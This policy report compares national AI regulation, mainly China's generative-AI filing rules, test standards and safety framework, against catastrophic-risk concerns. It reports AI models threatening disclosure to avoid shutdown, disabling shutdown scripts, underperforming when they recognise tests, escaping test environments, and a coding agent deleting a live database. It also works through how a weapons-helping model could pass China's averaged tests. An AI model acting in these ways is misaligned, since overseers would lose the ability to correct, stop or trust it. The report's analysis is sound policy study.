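# Whether national safety cultures produce catastrophic-risk AI regulation or only content control

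## The question and the terms needed to compare regimes

AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Its aims differ from place to place. Some rules limit what a chatbot may say or require companies to label synthetic images. Others protect individuals from fraud, discrimination or loss of privacy. A newer and smaller group addresses the risk that a very capable AI system could help someone kill large numbers of people, or that people could lose the ability to shut such a system down. A state can actively control speech and protect consumers while doing almost nothing about these catastrophic risks.

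The gap is plainest in China. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet, data and AI regulator, has required companies to register public generative AI services that could sway opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before launch. A provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", so the CAC can hold back a model over its political answers. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for. Yet in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) found that the rules in place at the end of 2025 aimed mainly at content and security harms. The required tests did not cover help with building weapons or loss of control over the model, and the researchers urged regulators to add both.

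Chinese authorities have issued more policy documents since then. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists official opinions on AI agents from May 2026 and a third edition of the national AI safety framework from September. The 2025 finding is therefore a starting point, and its explanation is disputed.

### Two rival claims

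One view is that the gap is temporary, because a government that habitually acts early against danger will address the worst dangers once it understands them, using the systems it has already built. Zhang and colleagues collect a fair amount of evidence for this view. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI controllable. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The pre-launch assessment also already exists, and adding a test to it is easier than creating a new assessment.

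The rival view is that precaution follows existing fears. Rulers regulate what threatens their rule, and elected politicians regulate what voters complain about. Both tendencies produce rules on speech, privacy and consumer harm long before rules on engineered pandemics. Zhang and colleagues review two works that fit this account. A study by Zou and co-authors found that an emphasis on content safety runs through China's AI rules, and a 2024 Asia Society analysis put control of information at the top of the government's implicit ranking of risks. If this view is right, content rules will not necessarily lead to rules on catastrophic risk, and regulators may only get better at controlling content.

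Even if the second view is right, a regulator might begin with content for reasons that have little to do with censorship. Fraud and deepfakes already hurt people, while no AI catastrophe has happened. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rank criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns today, and say the triggers of catastrophe are poorly understood. They still want dangerous-capability tests before deployment wherever the damage would be widespread and hard to reverse.

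The disagreement resembles an older one in the study of culture and risk, over whether societies differ in how cautious they are or in what they are cautious about. These two claims have different testable implications. If general caution produces catastrophic-risk rules, heavy regulators should acquire them, perhaps late, and light regulators should mostly lack them. If caution follows existing fears, a heavy regulator may lack such rules and a light regulator may have them. The first claim does not easily explain why California and New York both passed laws on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, when the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. But both claims are consistent with a lag of a few years in China, so the gap in 2025 cannot show which is right.

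### The harms and their names

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations by which a society or an organisation notices danger and decides how much precaution to take. A small example is the blameless postmortem, common in the software industry, in which staff investigate a failure without punishing anyone so that the people closest to it will talk. If a country's safety culture is used to explain its AI laws, the evidence for that culture has to come from something other than those laws, because otherwise the explanation is circular.

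Catastrophic risk is the risk of one event causing mass death or billions of dollars in damage, but definitions vary. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with both China's disaster-relief plan and California's law. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example. These casualty figures differ by about five orders of magnitude, so two laws that both mention catastrophe may cover quite different events.

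Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause such an event. Chin divides misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons into a hazard (a model has weapons-relevant capabilities), an event (somebody uses its help to make and release an agent) and a consequence (many people are injured or die). This distinction matters for regulation because a developer can test for the hazard before release but mostly cannot observe the event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies have already responded to the hazard, adding safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

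Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and it does not require a malicious user. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe tests, set in fictional companies, in which models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to try to avoid being replaced or shut down.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The standard example is a model that escapes its developer's servers, copies itself and acquires resources. Misalignment is one possible cause, but not the only one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI gains control. Bengio and colleagues include a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control erodes. The term can also cover much smaller events. According to *Signals in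 the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recount a July 2025 incident that arguably also qualifies, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. A rule that mentions loss of control may concern deleted files or the end of human authority, so its wording has to specify which.

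Content control covers rules on what an AI system may say or show, including political censorship, labelling, and the Chinese requirement to uphold core socialist values. Consumer harm is harm to individual users or to people subject to AI decisions. It includes fraud, discrimination, privacy loss and emotional dependence. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a scheme in which criminals used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and persuaded people to pay fees or install malware.

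Content control and protection against misuse can look alike in written rules. A rule that forbids a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions restricts what the model says without showing what it could help someone do if they got past the restriction. Catastrophic-risk regulation has to address that capability.

### Frontier models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the models that qualify keep changing, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define the frontier by capability and set no numerical threshold.

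Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish the weights, the learned numbers (also called parameters) that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify the model. With open weights, a developer cannot watch for suspicious requests or withdraw access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy for users to remove. A regulator can therefore be sure of having an effect on such models only before their release.

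A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues distinguish question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multi-step tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and uplift studies, which measure how much further people get with the model than with the other tools available to them. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities.

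A frontier safety policy is a developer's written commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to apply specified safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached such a threshold, so it launched the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and against attempts to bypass safeguards.

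Legislators also need a line that a company can check before it has tested anything. Several laws draw it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a large language model a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the six. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

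6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. This model used twelve times that much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

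The formula is approximate but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a 30% error. They also let developers estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed achieved.

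The choice of which parameters to count can move a model across a legal threshold. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each token, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). Counted that way, a model of this size trained on the example's 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold.

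Compute is an increasingly weak proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues defend it because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it, but they concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and that tuning after the main training run can add specific skills with little extra compute.

### Six questions for every regime

With these terms, the same questions can go to Beijing, Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington.

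1. Which harm does the rule name? The label "safety" settles little, least of all in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.
2. Does the duty bind? A binding rule carries legal consequences when a company breaks it, and guidance does not. Some instruments sit in between. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that stays out must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding duties.
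3. What triggers the duty? China's registration requirement depends on a service's public reach and influence on opinion, the EU's heaviest model duties largely on training compute. A powerful model with no public users can escape a trigger of the Chinese kind.
4. What must a developer do before release? It may have to publish a document, run tests or wait for approval.
5. Does the rule cover internal use? Developers run models in-house before release and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work. Damage does not have to wait for a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had reached and affected real outside systems.
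6. What happens on breach? Under the EU's Act the Commission can order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The answers carry different weight. A document that names a risk is evidence that officials have thought about it, but it is easy for the state to write and obliges no developer to do anything. Voluntary promises are also weak evidence, because a company can choose not to keep them, whereas a legal duty removes that choice. Twenty companies promised at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing collective action problems.

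It does so reliably only if somebody enforces it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, order a recall or impose fines were to start a year later. The Commission insisted that the duties held in the meantime, and some companies may well have complied early, but we can't tell that from the text of the Act. The EU is not unusual in writing rules before it can check compliance. Of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, 16 had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents.

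The comparison should still include guidance. Zhang and colleagues cite research that describes a shift in Chinese AI governance from "soft law first" towards a mix of guidance and binding rules, so a non-binding text may be an early version of a binding rule. Until a regulator makes it binding, the text can help forecast how the regime will develop, but it does not change developers' obligations.

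## What China's generative AI rules require before a service is released

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven government bodies, including the CAC, issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has 24 articles. Articles 2, 4 and 17 largely determine what a company must do before launch.

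### The Interim Measures and the stricter draft

Under Article 2, the measures cover the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes services offered through a programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house without any obligations under these measures.

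Article 4 sets duties for every service in scope. Providers and users must uphold core socialist values, which rules out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism or spreads false and harmful information. They must also take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, avoid endangering other people's health or infringing their privacy and reputation, and make services more transparent and accurate. These duties extend beyond politics, but the article does not mention dangerous capabilities.

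Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launching a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The measures don't define that phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open to everyone is the obvious case.

The draft that the CAC published on 11 April 2023 was stricter. Its Article 6 required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text keeps that requirement only for services that could sway public opinion. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, attributes the revision to public feedback and considers the final version more tolerant of immature services and friendlier to innovation.

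When the regulators loosened the draft, they kept the assessment only for services that might move public opinion or mobilise people. A service's reach is a poor proxy for catastrophic risk, because a model with few users can still help one of them build a weapon. Reach was a more defensible proxy for harm in 2023, when models could do much less.

### One chatbot's route to a filing number

The Interim Measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, provided those instructions in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Unlike the preliminary draft from October 2023, it includes a security assessment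 of the supply chain for a model's underlying hardware and software.

In April 2025, the authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003. It took effect that November. The figures below come from the full translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes the standard as "recommended", so it is not binding on its own. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, which gives any company that wants to file a strong reason to follow it. Several of those companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft it.

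A company launching a generative AI service in China must first check its training data. Before collecting anything from a website, data vendor or open dataset, it must sample the content. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and discard any source above 5%.

The company then filters all the remaining data. To check the result, assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of text and 4,000 images by hand, and at least 96% of each must be clean. They also run automated tools over at least 10% of each type of data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The company needs consent for personal information, and contracts or collection records for much of the rest. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

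The company must train and test its annotators, the people who label examples for the model to learn from. The person who labels an item may not also review it, and at least one reviewer must approve each item meant to make the model safer.

The company also builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under the heading of core socialist values and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has wide discretion over the other 7,500.

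Then it tests the model itself, with three banks of questions that it writes and refreshes at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by automated tools | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
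| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The content test applies to what the standard defines as the model's original, unprocessed output, so the company cannot pass merely by adding a word filter to a model whose output would fail. The bank of questions the model is expected to answer tests whether it refuses too often. These questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 such questions, so a chatbot that refuses all political questions will fail.

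The company also needs staff to monitor the running service, a channel for complaints, and a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Users must have a convenient way to stop the company from training on what they type, such as an option within four clicks of the main screen. If the chatbot is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit how long children spend on it.

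The company then files through the local office of the CAC. Beijing has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and 216 large models there had completed the procedure by February 2026. Once online, the service must show its model's name and filing number. If the company had instead called someone else's filed model through an API, it would have needed only a local registration.

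By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025. There were therefore 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

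It is unclear how thoroughly anyone checks compliance. CSET's introduction to the translation of the standard questions whether the more stringent requirements are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. The standard requires a new safety assessment after an important update, but the company organises that assessment in-house.

### Weapons and the 31 risks

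An appendix to the standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
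| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers, for instance in medicine | 20 |

These groups closely follow the five paragraphs of Article 4, which probably explains why none of them covers catastrophic risks. The standard does not mention CBRN weapons, deception by a model or loss of control.

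Some of the 31 categories could still cover help with weapons. If a tester asked the chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it supplied a method, the tester could record a failure under promotion of terrorism, promotion of violence, endangering national security, or endangering another person's health. A residual category also covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. A conscientious company would surely count the answer as a failure under one of these.

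But the rules do not require the company to ask the question. The company writes its own question bank, and all 50 questions on terrorism could be about slogans and propaganda. The wording also fits poorly, since plain laboratory instructions do not promote anything. Endangering health fits better, but it is not among the 17 risks that the bank of questions to refuse must cover.

The scoring is a more serious problem, because a model could help with every weapons question in both tests and still pass. Suppose the company devotes all its terrorism questions to weapons and otherwise keeps its question banks to the minimum sizes. A random sample of 1,000 from the main bank would contain about 25 weapons questions (50 ÷ 2,000 × 1,000). If the model helped with all of them, it would lose 2.5 percentage points, and it needs only 90% to pass. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 sampled questions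 would concern weapons (20 ÷ 500 × 300). A model that answered those 12 and refused the rest would score 96%, above the 95% threshold.

Article 14 of the Interim Measures would still require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. An average score is a sensible measure of insults or factual errors, where the damage grows with the number of bad answers, but it is the wrong measure when one answer could contribute to mass death.

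### Internal use, open weights and hidden capability

The Article 2 exemption for internal use spares universities and start-ups paperwork on experiments the public will never see. It barely weakens content control, since an unreleased model cannot spread rumours, but it leaves a larger gap in protection against loss of control, which can happen before launch.

Models released only as open weights probably do not have to be filed either. The Interim Measures regulate services, and the text does not settle whether publishing weights counts as one. Anyone who runs a public chatbot in China on those weights, including the original developer, has to file it, but a person who downloads the model and runs it privately does not.

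Even the full procedure tests a chatbot's outputs and leaves its capabilities largely unmeasured. It includes no uplift studies or multi-step agent tasks. A model that knows how to enhance a virus but declines to explain gets the same mark as one that knows no virology. A weak model that tries to help and gets the science wrong may score worse than either. The same thresholds apply to a modest customer-facing chatbot and a frontier model.

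A few clauses come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and audit the development software for vulnerabilities. They must also have emergency measures for the model and monitor for malicious inputs. Services used in critical infrastructure or automatic control must have protection suited to the level of risk. These engineering requirements are useful, and some would help in a serious incident, but they mainly address tampering, attacks and ordinary failure. Companies are not required to test whether a model would try to evade human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers, but it is nonbinding guidance.

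### Labels and artificial companions

Later rules have added duties about content and its effects on users. Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video under earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technologies that generate or alter media. Those earlier rules have been in force since January 2023, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI law by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), describes their focus as the authenticity of such content.

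Separate labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes must carry visible labels that survive downloading and export. Platforms must also check files for hidden labels and warn viewers about content they suspect is synthetic. The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, while the standard for safety testing is only recommended.

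Five government bodies issued the companion rules as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that they do not cover customer service, work assistants, education and research tools that involve no such interaction.

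Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists the conduct prohibited in human-like AI interaction services, including subversion, separatism, content that encourages suicide or self-harm, attempts to extract private information, excessive flattery that fosters dependence, and emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of addiction. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also notes extra protection for elderly users. Security assessment and algorithm filing requirements apply to these services too.

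The rules seem to have changed products at once. ByteDance and Alibaba both announced that on the day the rules took effect they would withdraw custom agents (characters and assistants set up by users) from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. ByteDance called this a product adjustment, but the timing makes compliance the most likely explanation. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person.

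In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) see a broader shift in regulation in 2026, from algorithms and content towards AI's effects on people's minds, behaviour and relationships. They place the companion rules alongside draft rules on digital humans and the trial measures on ethics review that ten government bodies issued on 2 April.

Chinese regulators identified emotional dependence among users as a new harm, wrote binding duties to address it, and brought them into force three months after publication. This is fairly good evidence that they care about more than political speech, but weaker evidence that they will do the same for catastrophic risk. Emotional dependence was already visible when the rules appeared, which also fits the view that regulators respond to harms people already fear.

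### Enforcement and the case for the regime

Defenders of the rules can point to many requirements unrelated to censorship. Of the 31 risks, 23 fall outside the group on core socialist values, and that group also includes terrorism and obscenity, which many democracies restrict too. Providers need as many test questions for each discrimination risk as for each subversion risk, but only half as many keywords. The Interim Measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information and let individuals ask to see, correct or delete their data. Providers must also take steps to keep children from becoming addicted to their services. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits, as Xie and colleagues note.

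Supporters also argue that such rules make competition healthier. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Guo, expects the companion measures to discourage companies from maximising immersion and user loyalty. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes the rules as a response to the industry's rapid growth and increasingly prominent problems, including emotional dependence.

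Officials enforce the rules. In February 2026 the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms over unlabelled AI content (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*). In April it summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content effectively (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). The products were the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. The measures included orders to correct the failures, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

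A national campaign against the misuse of AI applications began the same month. Its first stage targeted services that had not filed, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also removed nine open-source datasets.

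The second stage focused on false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. It led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake disaster footage, sexual content in chatbot characters, and AI parodies of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. In November the regulator's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) announced action against another 3,961 accounts that had used AI to impersonate public figures.

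These totals come from the regulator and measure activity better than they measure harm prevented. Most of the accounts named as examples belong to people posting on social media, so the figures are weak evidence of how strictly officials treat the companies that train large models. Those companies can face substantial penalties. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), according to Mills.

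None of the cases in these announcements involves help with weapons or a developer losing control of a model. The closest example to catastrophic misuse is in the report on the campaign's first stage, which credits MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

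## China's guidance on catastrophic risk and loss of control

Chinese officials have written about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control since 2024, but mostly in guidance. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and partner bodies draft under the CAC's direction and have updated every September. None of its three versions is legally binding. TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

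TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three groups: flaws in a model, its data or its hardware; misuse and accidents when people apply it; and wider effects on society, including escape from human control. The catalogue includes hallucinated answers, biased training data and models that resist shutdown.

### Three versions compared

The 2024 version of China's guidance described loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as a trigger.

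In 2026 TC260 described behaviour that had reportedly already occurred in AI models. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions. Some broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concluded that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and casts doubt on safety evaluations. This doubt also applies to China's own pre-launch tests, which sample a model's answers on the assumption that the public will get similar ones.

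The preface also discusses self-accelerating improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable. The committee already sees signs of it and wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress exceed what humans can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, gave a similar warning that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Expert advice may be reaching the drafters, but the idea was fairly well known by 2026, so they could have found it elsewhere.

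The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that malicious users might obtain weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version explained how this could happen, since models learn from broad datasets that may contain the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can also search outside documents while they answer. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the drafters' fear that extremists could use such systems to design, make and use these weapons.

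Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material on these weapons and on missiles out of the training data. Such filtering reduces the information a model learns, whereas banning keywords only restricts its output. Filtering is less effective when a model can look up the missing material.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a white paper that was apparently the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. In September 2026, days before the third version of the Framework came out, *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had also flagged biological risks from AI.

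The guidance addressed open weights later, in its 2025 version, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. It warned that flaws in a published model spread to everything built on it, and that open weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models of their own. The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

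In the 2026 text, TC260 acknowledges more frankly that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot send a repair to every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. The third version lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These prohibitions may deter companies but are hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home.

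In 2025, human control became a governing principle under the heading of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. A new appendix put human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI and reserved final decisions at critical stages for people. For extreme situations, the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an emergency stop. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

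The third version keeps the principle and gives runaway agents as its leading example. It also adds an annex on managing the risks of agents, the longest of its three annexes at about nine pages in Chinese. But the reports of disabled shutdown scripts weaken the previous year's remedy, an emergency stop. The stop works only if the model cannot disable it, so a developer would have to test for that as well as install one.

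In the same document's opening statement of principles, TC260 calls innovative development the "first priority" (第一要务), although it also describes preventing AI risks as the start and end point of governance. It promises room for trial and error through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. In the sentence on catastrophic risk, TC260 calls for active research into consensus guidelines but sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

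The list of risks even includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Officials who see a chip shortage as an AI safety risk may well support faster development on safety grounds.

### From guidance to standards

Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has the interview in English. Companies therefore have some reason to read the Framework closely, even though regulators cannot fine them merely for departing from it.

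The system for checking compliance is also incomplete. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes it as combining company self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards still had to be built up. Both comments appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website.

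Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after the Framework's first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted that plans for technical standards now included frontier risks.

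According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version introduced a method for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the method into a formal standard, which regulators of individual sectors could adapt. Because the method considers intelligence, it could cover a powerful model with few users, which the filing rules may miss.

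TC260 then turned to agents, making their safety one of six priorities in its 2026 work plan. A committee report proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control.

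Standards gain force when binding rules rely on them, as the filing and labelling rules do. The Interim Measures do not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so they would not give force to a standard for such tests.

Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards as evidence that the Framework leads to binding rules. But those standards concern content, and Chinese law required labels on synthetic media before the Framework existed. The example shows that TC260 can finish a standard quickly when regulators want it. It is weaker evidence that the passages on weapons or loss of control will also lead to binding rules.

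Legislators have moved cautiously on AI security in general. The revised Cybersecurity Law contains a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. In 2025 Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules, and was maintaining its influence through the annual Framework instead. The CAC did, however, address emotional dependence in its binding rules on AI companions of April 2026. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

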